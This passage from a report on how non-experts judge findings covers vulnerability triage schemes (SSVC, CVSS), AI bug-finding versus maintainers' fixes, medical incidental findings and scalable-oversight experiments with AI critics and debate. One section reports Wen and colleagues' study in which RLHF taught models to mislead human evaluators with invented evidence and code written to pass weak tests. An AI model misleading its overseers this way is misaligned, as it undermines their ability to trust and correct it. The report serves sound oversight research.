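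The same arithmetic can be used to decide whether to investigate before acting. Suppose a records server is equally likely to be open to the internet or internal, and nobody knows which. Without more information, the best choice is to patch it in a month, at an average cost of €7,250. If the hospital checks first, it can patch an exposed server tonight for €8,000 or an internal one next month for €2,500, an average of €5,250. The check is therefore worth up to €2,000, much more than an hour of a network engineer's time would cost.

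Comparing average losses can mislead when one possible loss would be ruinous. A 2% chance of losing €500,000 has the same expected loss as a certain bill for €10,000, but a small clinic that could not survive the larger loss might sensibly pay far more than €10,000 to avoid that risk. Some losses, such as a patient's death, are hard to express in euros.

### SSVC: questions that lead to an action

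Few organisations could fill in a table like that for every flaw. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in 2019, replaces probabilities and sums of money with a short series of questions, whose answers lead through a decision tree to an action. Software suppliers and the organisations that use their products have separate trees. *What is SSVC?*, from the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), describes the general version, which has four outcomes: defer, scheduled (part of normal maintenance), out-of-cycle (sooner than that, perhaps with extra resources) and immediate.

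In CISA's 2022 version, the analyst first checks whether attackers are already using the flaw, or whether a method of attack is at least public. The analyst then checks whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control of the component. Finally, the analyst rates how much essential work depends on the component and how badly people could be hurt, and combines the two into a single rating of low, medium or high. There is no "unknown" option, so an analyst who doesn't know an answer has to make the most reasonable assumption.

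Suppose there is a flaw in an appointment system that supports essential work at several hospitals, and an attack could cause some patients physical distress. A method of attack is public, attackers could automate it, and it would give them total control of the system. The combined rating for mission and well-being is medium, and the tree leads to "Track*", which means that the hospitals should monitor the flaw closely and fix it on their usual schedule. If attackers then start using the method, the outcome changes to "Act", skipping "Attend", which means that the hospitals' leaders should get involved and staff should fix the flaw as soon as possible.

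CISA's June 2026 directive to federal agencies uses a simpler table, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in full. It has four questions with two answers each:

| In CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if not publicly exposed | Deadline if publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
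| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

If a flaw is not in the catalogue but attackers can automate an attack that gives them total control, an agency has three days to fix it on an exposed machine and 60 days on any other.

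Neither version adjusts the priority for how difficult the fix is, although CISA's 2022 guide recommends recording that difficulty. The 2026 table also leaves out what the machine is for, so an exposed machine that hosts a canteen menu has the same deadline as one that holds patient records.

In *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, CERT/CC tested how well analysts agreed when they used an early draft of SSVC. Six analysts, five of whom had written the method, assessed nine flaws from both the supplier's and a user's point of view. Everyone had the same information about each flaw. They first worked alone, then discussed their differences and could change their answers. CERT/CC measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

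Agreement between analysts, measured by kappa, was 0.81 on whether attackers were using the flaw, 0.68 on technical impact and 0.48 on exposure. It was only 0.15 on the effect on an organisation's mission and 0.12 on safety. On the final decision, it was 0.23 for suppliers and 0.30 for users. Kappa may overstate the disagreement, because it treats neighbouring answers and opposite extremes as equally different, and no two analysts were more than two steps apart on the five-level safety scale. But CERT/CC thinks the analysts' shared background raised their agreement. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the test and did not run it again, so the results are weak evidence about later versions. Different people may well apply the 2026 table more consistently, since it omits the two questions that caused the most disagreement.

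In the same test, the usual SSVC answers led to quite different priorities from CVSS scores. A flaw that let an attacker make an insulin pump deliver a dose had a CVSS score of only 5.3 (medium), but the SSVC answers led to an out-of-cycle fix. A flaw in a company's treasury software scored 8.8 (high), but under SSVC it could wait for scheduled maintenance.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four systems, including SSVC, CVSS and EPSS, on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four, according to the summary in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026). Four random lists would share about half a flaw on average, so five is not much agreement. But the systems measure different things, so a severe flaw that nobody attacks can properly rank high on one list and low on another.

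Two teams that agree on every answer can still choose different actions. Because the teams may be willing to accept different amounts of risk, CERT/CC considers this legitimate if each team writes down its choices and applies them consistently.

### Which bugs maintainers fix

Choices like these also determine which ordinary bugs get fixed. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the bugs that AI agents find with the bugs that maintainers fix in *PROBE*, released in October. They took the code of 20 open-source Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects as it stood on 1 January 2025. They searched 13,254 later changes for bugs that were already present on that date and that maintainers fixed by July 2026, which produced a reference set of 2,457 bugs. They then had agents built on ten AI models search the old code, and counted how many of the agents' findings matched a bug in the set.

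Most of the findings were probably real. A panel of AI models examined 100 findings from each of nine models, tried to write a working demonstration of each finding, and judged about 85% valid. One of the researchers graded 180 of these without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings that both could decide. But across the 20 projects, at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. The most thorough search found 20.8% of the reference bugs.

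The 8.1% should be compared with a figure well below 100%, because maintainers will keep fixing old bugs after July 2026. From the pace of fixes so far, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will have fixed between 5,200 and 5,900 of the original bugs within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. If a perfect finder reported exactly those bugs, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the reference set, since 2,457 is 26% of the highest estimate and 47% of the lowest. The agents' best result is still less than a third of 26%.

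These estimates depend on the curve chosen to extend the trend. Three curves fit the first 18 months fairly well, but with no time limit, one predicts about 13,000 fixes in total and another almost 750,000. The researchers count only fixes within ten years because they assume that people tend to find the more relevant bugs first and that bugs found much later don't matter.

The reference set contains mistakes too. An AI agent reviewed all 2,457 bugs and rejected 209, for example because the code was not wrong. A person who checked a sample of 100 rejected 12, and the agent had rejected 17 of the same 100. They agreed on only six rejections, and their overall agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.29). The team could not tell which rejections to trust, so it kept every bug. An error rate of around 10% would not explain why more than nine in ten findings had no match, but even whether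 maintainers fixed a bug can be hard to establish.

### Unimportant, or unnoticed?

If agents find real bugs that maintainers haven't fixed, the maintainers may not care about them or may not know about them. Paina's team favours the first explanation, at least in part, arguing that if maintainers only lacked time, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones. Instead, wrong calculations or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a type of input the code was supposed to accept made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes.

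That argument shows that a shortage of time can't be the only cause, but it doesn't rule out that maintainers failed to notice the bugs. When a program rejects a valid file, the user sees an error and complains, but when it returns a slightly wrong number, the user may never find out. Such unnoticed bugs would go unfixed even if maintainers would have considered them urgent. The agents mostly read code, while maintainers also hear from people who run it, and the researchers suggest that this affects what each group finds. A better test would show maintainers a random sample of the findings and record which ones they fix.

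In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in Java code. Of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, they filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%) but fixed only 640 (16%), according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018). The paper concludes that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

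Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers see it and take no positive action, even if the warning is correct. An incorrect warning doesn't count as one if it leads a developer to improve the code. Google allows up to 10% of the warnings it shows during code review to be effective false positives. If developers click "Not useful" too often on a check's warnings, the team disables the check until its author has improved it.

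This is a sensible way to protect developers' time, but it only measures whether people act on a warning, and they sometimes dismiss correct ones. Google's developers complained about once a week that one check was wrong, when each time they had misunderstood how a text-formatting function worked. Someone who looked only at the clicks would have concluded that the check was useless, but the complaints stopped when the team reworded the warning to explain the function.

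Developers' responses also depend on when a problem is reported. In Google's surveys, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were compiling new code to be real, but only 21% of those flagged in code already in the shared codebase. By that stage, testing and review have usually caught the worst mistakes, and changing the code takes more effort. A scan of old software therefore tends to find problems that people have managed to live with. It is even harder to tell why a problem hasn't been fixed when a project has a large backlog. Anthropic's dashboard, for example, shows thousands of reported findings that still have no released patch.

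An overseer can also limit how many findings arrive. In PROBE, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna reported an average of 2,774 bugs when they examined each project in small sections, and 7.0% matched a maintainer's fix. When an agent got one simple instruction to audit the whole project, it reported 65 bugs in total, and 32.3% matched. The section-by-section search produced about 170 more matches, but with about 16 extra reports to read for each one. A team with two people to read reports might prefer the shorter list.

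### Chains of tests after incidental findings

In medicine, investigating further can be the most burdensome part of the response. A small abnormality leads to a second scan, which may lead to a biopsy or a hospital stay. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, surveyed 376 American doctors in general internal medicine and geriatrics, and nearly all had seen such a chain. Most had seen an incidental finding lead to an invasive test (77%), an emergency visit (55%) or a hospital stay (51%).

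About 91% of the doctors had seen at least one chain reveal something important and treatable, and 59% had seen one reveal a cancer. But 31% saw a chain with no important, treatable finding at least monthly, while 15% saw a useful one that often. Most doctors (87%) said that patients had been harmed, usually through anxiety, the burden of treatment or expense, and 16% reported physical harm. These are percentages of doctors, not of patients, and they rely on the doctors' memories. Fewer than half of the eligible doctors responded, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

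Doctors sometimes ordered more tests for reasons other than how dangerous the finding looked. Asked about their most recent case, 59% of those who investigated further said the finding seemed clinically important, 44% cited local custom, 31% cited fear of a lawsuit and 20% cited a request from the patient. More than half of all the doctors knew of no guideline for the situation.

*How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* describes a newer German study in which 2,969 people had a whole-body scan, and 10% of the scans led to further investigation. Over two years, outpatient care cost an average of €2,839 for people who had the scan and €2,547 for those who did not. If the €292 difference came entirely from the 10% who had further investigation, it would be about €2,900 for each of them. But people who agree to a scan may also use more health care in general, so the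 scan may not have caused all of the difference.

These costs vary widely from person to person, which an average doesn't show. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* traced the follow-up of 15 people whose scans had shown something unexpected. For half of them, follow-up cost 771 Swiss francs or less. One person with a liver lesion needed several scans, a hospital stay and surgery, which cost 35,208 francs, or 78% of the total for all 15. Three of the 15 had operations.

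This is the argument for watchful waiting, which means checking again later and treating only if the condition gets worse. It works best when the condition changes slowly, a later test can detect the change, and treatment would still be effective by then. Small lung nodules meet these criteria, so the Fleischner rules offer a repeat scan for some and no follow-up for others. The survey and the cost studies can't show how much harm waiting would prevent, because none of them compared patients whose doctors waited with similar patients whose doctors investigated immediately.

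Waiting also requires someone to remember to check again. In *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department*, a study of possible tumours found by chance in emergency patients, 72% of the patients went straight home, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan, without which a patient is not being monitored. The researchers used guideline thresholds to estimate that 15% to 20% of the cases could be overdiagnosis, so many of the other patients needed to be called back.

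Waiting is less suitable for software flaws, because attacks can begin overnight. Hellsten's team summarises research by Tan and colleagues in which EPSS scores changed for an average of 677 flaws a day, with increases more than three times as common as decreases. The share of increases was highest among medium-severity flaws, the ones an overseer is likely to put on a watch list. A watch list for software should therefore state which source to check, how often to check it, and what event would trigger a fix.

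### Errors in published papers

The harm from an error in a research paper seldom grows quickly, but other researchers may build on the error for years. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. The team then examined all 316 flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

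The researchers classed 86 of the 263 mistakes as substantive and the checker classed 76 that way, with 62 in common. Their kappa was about 0.66, which is much better agreement than among the reviewers of PROBE's reference set. But the checker called 24 of the researchers' 86 substantive mistakes minor, so an editor who read only the ones it labelled substantive would miss more than a quarter. The proportion of substantive mistakes is higher than it would be in ordinary papers, because the researchers chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake.

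Bianchi and colleagues called a mistake "substantive" if it could change some of the results, alter their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious, so a substantive mistake doesn't necessarily change a conclusion. They did not count how many of the 86 changed one, but they say most of the mistakes the checker found did not alter a paper's main conclusions.

Their examples need different corrections. One robotics paper gave the number of steps in a procedure as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Only its authors can look up which is right, and they could fix the error with a small change to the online version. Another paper had two faulty lines in its proof of a true theorem, and replacing them with the correct lines the checker supplied would be enough.

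The researchers constructed a counterexample to a theorem in a paper on neural networks for graphs. Readers who have relied on the theorem need a prominent notice, and the paper's authors should work out whether a narrower version is true. The most serious case was a single error that undermined three of the four main theoretical results in a paper on optimal control. A result can be true even if its proof is wrong, so the authors deserve a chance to find another proof. If they can't, the paper needs a formal correction that withdraws those results, or a retraction if little of value remains without them.

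The right correction sometimes depends on how the rest of the paper uses the mistake. One paper wrongly stated that multiplying two matrices of a certain kind always gives another of the same kind. The checker called the mistake minor, but the human reviewer called it substantive. To choose a correction, someone has to check whether any later step depends on the false statement.

The checker's suggested corrections also need review. It suggested fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes (75.8%) were right, so it gave a correct fix for 65% of the mistakes. An editor who applied every suggestion without checking would have published 50 inadequate corrections. The checker offered no immediate fix for the other 33 mistakes, often because the paper would have needed substantial rewriting.

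It also makes sense to look for further errors before publishing a correction, since a second correction would make more work for the authors and confuse readers more. Bianchi's checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so running a second or third one is worthwhile, although Litvak did not measure how many false alarms each would add. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. An editor can look for some of those by asking the authors what they left out.

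## What experiments show about non-experts

Researchers have often tested how well people judge material outside their own field, usually by giving them problems with known answers and counting how many they get right. Much of this work is part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most of those experiments tested whether participants could tell that a problem existed, by asking them to decide whether an answer was wrong or to find the mistake in it. The main evidence on severity comes from software security, and a large experiment on response comes from medicine.

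### Finding mistakes with an AI critic

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether criticisms from an AI model help people find real mistakes in summaries of short texts. Contract workers wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot mistake. Other workers then looked for faults, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. Some of them also saw eight criticisms from the model. Those who saw the criticisms found the planted mistake 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't.

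The people who had planted the mistakes also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from workers with AI help and 73% from workers without it, so the help did not make workers noticeably more careless. But workers with help made more criticisms. The number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which means the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

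Two years later, OpenAI researchers tried the idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and had others from the same group review the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did, even though the reviewers could run the programs and spent about 50 minutes on each. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience in the programming language but sometimes didn't know the library a program used, so they were similar to an overseer whose general background doesn't quite cover the problem.

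CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. They deleted some of its false and trivial points but kept others, so their reviews contained fewer such points than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided reviewers. In one published example, CriticGPT found a real security hole in a program that opens files, then warned that opening files in read-only mode could also create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues point out that it overstated the severity of its other comments on that program.

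The benefit disappeared on harder programs. Reviewers had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and a faulty solution to a programming competition problem, and could not run either. Comments from an early AI critic made no significant difference, mainly because the critic could not find the bugs itself.

People can also question an AI system about its own answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than the model did alone or they did unaided. This experiment also tested whether people can check that a problem is real, in the sense that participants had to work out which answer was true.

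Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on factual questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that talking to the model did any harm. But someone could do well without ever detecting a mistake, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If participants' own knowledge accounts for much of the improvement, people who know less about the subject should expect to improve less.

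Recchia's team then ran two experiments with questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge. Participants knew that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people talked to it about questions on which it was right 75% of the time, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall, presumably because the argument for the wrong answer misled some people when the model was right.

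In the second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, and some also had the model's suggestions for how to check them. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. An overseer who feels surer of a finding after looking it up should therefore not put much weight on that feeling.

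### Judging a debate between AI systems

In a debate, two copies of an AI model argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could identify the true answer this way. Each question had two possible answers and was about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judges could not.

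Human judges answering questions about stories they could not read were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on a similar set of hard questions. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were right 78% of the time. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

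Debaters could also quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text, so judges could rely on it without trusting the debater. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. When judges still chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotations.

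Judges were right more often when they were more confident. When they only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their decisions, and 94% of those decisions were right. Given their overall accuracy, they must have been right in about 77% of the remaining cases.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended debate to subjects with no hidden text, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judges lacked, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone. The judges were weaker AI models standing in for people, so the experiment didn't test non-experts directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also evaluates debate mainly as a way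 to label answers for training, not as help for human judges.

Two recent experiments tested people on subjects about which many of them started with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

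In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, where a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

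This is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not high when there are only two options. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. With a group that small, the true rate after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so it is not clear that people did better than a coin toss. Combining several people's decisions in a weighted vote gave a better result, 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Carro's team also tested whether what people learned carried over to a related question on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

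The difference between 88% and 57.6% could have several causes. Khan's team trained its judges for weeks and kept only the 21 best of 30, while each participant in Carro's main experiment saw one debate, and many started from a false belief. Carro's participants also had only the debaters' word to go on, without the verified quotations that Khan's judges had. A non-expert who can't run or inspect anything is in the same position, however well both sides present the case.

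### When a model learns to win approval

Companies often train AI models by rewarding answers that people approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of. This training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can teach a model to give correct answers, but it can also teach it to give answers that only look correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured which of these happened. The researchers asked people only whether each answer was correct, so the study tested whether people could tell that a problem was real, not whether they could judge how much it mattered.

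In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers from the model before and after the training. Wen's team trained two versions of the reading model, one with rewards based on judgements of this task and one with rewards based on people's general preferences between chatbots.

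| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more accurate. In the reading task, the trained models used more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In programming, the results show that testing can mislead someone who doesn't know what to test. During training, the model got its reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. Before the training, a faulty program usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on these programs and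 wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

The student reviewers had no failing example, so they had to find one or conclude that there was none. This is much harder than confirming a bug with a reproducer, and it resembles the judgement behind a low severity rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of accepting an AI's reassurance than of accepting its bug reports.

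The percentages may not apply to current systems. The models were small and dated from 2023, and Wen's team deliberately based the programming reward on the way reviewers tested programs. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. That suggests the problem came from the weak tests behind the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. It is also a reason to find out whether people's opinions were used to train an AI system that grades its own findings.

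### Severity ratings by students and professionals

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest comparison of severity ratings from people with different levels of knowledge. It compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had studied security for three to four years, and 19 security professionals, who typically had six years' experience. After the same introduction to CVSS, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 real flaws using only a short public description of each. Participants did not have to check whether the flaws existed.

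The researchers compared the answers with those of the committee that maintains CVSS. An error of 1 means that someone was one level away from the official answer, for example by choosing "low" when it was "high". These are the average errors:

| Judgement | Computer science students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Attack complexity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
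| User interaction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Privileges required | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Confidentiality | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Integrity | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Availability | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The untrained computer science students did worst on the three questions about damage. Each question has three possible answers, so the averages and standard deviations are enough to work out how often each group was exactly right. For availability, they were right about 40% of the time, and about 22% of their answers were as wrong as possible ("none" instead of "high", or the reverse). Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The security students were right about 61% of the time and the professionals about 63%.

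How much mistakes like these change the score depends on the flaw. For a network flaw that only stops a service, choosing "low" for availability instead of "high" lowers the score from 7.5 (high) to 5.3 (medium), and choosing "none" lowers it to zero. But if the flaw also has a high impact on confidentiality and integrity, changing availability from "high" to "none" only lowers the score from 9.8 to 9.1, and both are critical. Allodi and colleagues found that all three groups' overall scores were only slightly off on average, but an average can be nearly right even when raters make large errors, if the errors are in opposite directions.

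The trained students did nearly as well as the professionals, who were significantly more accurate on only one of the seven questions, whether an attack needs a user to do something. Among the 13 professionals who described their backgrounds, each extra year of experience was associated with 14% lower odds of a mistake on this question and 20% lower odds on the one about privileges. Knowing about attack techniques cut the odds of a mistake on attack vector and complexity by half or more. Different parts of a severity rating seem to depend on different knowledge, and a person's job title is a poor guide to whether they have it.

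These results don't show that security training would turn a manager into a competent rater. The two groups of students came from different universities, and people who choose to study security may already have been better at such problems. The professionals had only three minutes and a short description, which gave them little chance to use their experience, so a longer assessment might have widened the gap between them and the students. The untrained group knew a lot about computers, so most managers or journal editors would probably do worse. The official answers are also opinions, and expert raters often disagree.

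The untrained students at least recognised that they were struggling. They were confident in only 26% of their assessments, compared with 51% for the security students and 48% for the professionals. For confidentiality and integrity, participants made fewer mistakes when they felt confident, but confidence was far from a reliable sign of accuracy. Allodi's team randomly picked one assessment by a computer science student as an example, and the student had been confident but got all seven answers wrong.

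Better information helps with some of these judgements. In *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS*, Allodi, Banescu and colleagues (2018) had 67 software engineering students score the severity of 16 flaws, again in 90 minutes, and randomly assigned extra information about the flaws. Details about the affected system, the method of attack and the type of flaw made the students more accurate. For a flaw in an old encryption protocol, students made fewer mistakes about the difficulty of the attack and about user interaction when they were given an explanation of what the attacker and the victim's computer each had to do.

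Information about known threats, such as published attack code or past incidents, made the students less accurate. That information matters for deciding how urgently to fix a flaw, but the CVSS base score is supposed to ignore it. More detail could also confuse people about the attack. More students chose the wrong answer about privileges when they got an extra explanation of a flaw in a Cisco network device, which said that the attacker would need access to the trusted side of the device. An overseer who asks an AI system for more background on a finding should therefore check which part of the rating each new fact affects.

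### Choosing where to seek care

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested how well 1,298 members of the British public chose a response to a medical problem. Participants read a description of a problem and imagined that they had it. They named conditions that might explain it and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and decided the correct answers.

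The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
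| Control group | 47.0% | Not significantly different from people using a model |

The models were much better at naming the condition than at choosing the right care. People who used them lost most of the benefit of the models' medical knowledge. They often left out important details when describing the symptoms. The model mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer.

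The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people with chatbots, but was not significantly better at choosing the level of care. If the choice of care depended mainly on recognising the condition, the control group should have been better at both. The comparison isn't conclusive, because this result doesn't prove that the groups were equally good at choosing care. Some people may also have chosen the right care because the symptoms were alarming, without knowing what caused them.

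The participants began with symptoms, whereas an overseer usually begins with a finding that already names the problem, as a letter saying "possible gallstones" does for a patient. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would have chosen if they had been given the diagnosis. A correct diagnosis would probably not have been enough, because even without users the models chose the wrong level of care in more than four out of ten cases. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better both at choosing care and at getting missing details from users.

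### The missing comparison

These experiments don't show whether non-experts are better at checking that a problem exists than at judging how much it matters. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people the same findings and measure how well they did both tasks. Few if any published experiments have done this.

Several experiments came close to testing whether non-experts can judge how much a fault matters. In one, by Saunders and colleagues, workers looked for faults in summaries and labelled each one as minor, medium, major or critical. The researchers checked only whether the faults were valid, not whether the labels were right. They used the labels to show that AI help led people to find more faults at every level, with the biggest increase among minor ones.

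In the CriticGPT study, programmers judged whether a review named a particular known bug and whether it contained any trivial complaints. They agreed with each other much more about the known bug. This is consistent with impact being harder to judge than existence, but the researchers had already told the programmers that the bug existed and described it, so they only had to match two descriptions. People can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate.

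Wen and colleagues asked only whether answers were correct. They list this as a limitation and suggest that more detailed judgements might be harder for a model to manipulate. Allodi's participants rated flaws they knew were real. Bean's participants answered two questions about the same case, but they had to come up with the diagnosis themselves.

Comparing results from different studies can't fill the gap. The percentages need adjusting first, because guessing between two answers gives a much higher score than guessing among five. If a is the share of correct answers and g is the share that guessing would get right, an adjusted score is

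(a − g) / (1 − g),

which is zero for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy.

| Judgement | Correct | By guessing | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer after a debate with verified quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 50% | 76% |
| True statement after a debate without them (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 50% | 15% |
| Effect of a flaw on availability, untrained students (Allodi and colleagues) | 40% | 33% | 10% |
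| The same judgement, professionals | 63% | 33% | 45% |
| Level of medical care, people using a chatbot (Bean and colleagues) | 44.2% | 20% | 30% |

The highest score and one of the lowest both come from tests of existence. They differ by 61 points, possibly because of differences in training, verified evidence or the participants' earlier beliefs. That is nearly as much as the largest gap in the table between existence and severity (66 points). Comparing only Khan's judges with Allodi's untrained students would suggest that existence is far easier to judge than severity, but comparing Carro's participants with Allodi's professionals would suggest the opposite.

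None of the experiments on judging whether a problem exists gave people both a reported problem and a program that demonstrates it, as curl's maintainers had. Khan's verified quotations are the closest equivalent. The claim that a non-expert can confirm a bug by running a reproducer rests on maintainers' experience and on the reasoning that a demonstration of a problem shows it exists. Researchers have not yet measured how often non-experts succeed at this, or how often they accept a misleading reproducer.

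Researchers may have avoided the comparison partly because it needs two sets of correct answers. A test can often settle whether a bug exists, but a reference severity rating requires a panel of experts, who will not always agree. Severity ratings are also less useful in scalable oversight research, where the aim is mostly to tell a model in training whether its answer was right.

A suitable experiment wouldn't have to be large. Suppose each participant judges 20 findings, half of them false, and gets one adjusted score for existence and another for severity. If the difference between a person's two scores typically varies by about 30 percentage points between people, 70 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of ten points. That is slightly fewer people than took part in Allodi's first experiment. The result would apply only to findings like those 20, so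 a broader conclusion would need more findings from several fields.

Participants in such an experiment should rate the severity of every finding as if it were real, including those they think are false. Otherwise, people who wrongly dismissed the difficult findings would be rating an easier set. The false findings should also come with reproducers, such as one that never calls the suspected software, because otherwise participants could get a perfect score by noticing which reports included a reproducer. Half of the participants should see the AI system's own severity rating, to show whether it helps them or merely replaces their judgement.

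A group of experts should also judge the same findings. If both groups scored lower on severity by the same amount, severity would be the harder question for everyone. A much larger drop among non-experts would be more useful to an overseer, because it would show how much accuracy non-experts could gain by passing the severity question to someone else. The experiment could also ask half of the non-experts about software they use in their own jobs, to test whether knowing a particular workplace makes up for some of that difference.

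## Dividing the work between non-experts and experts

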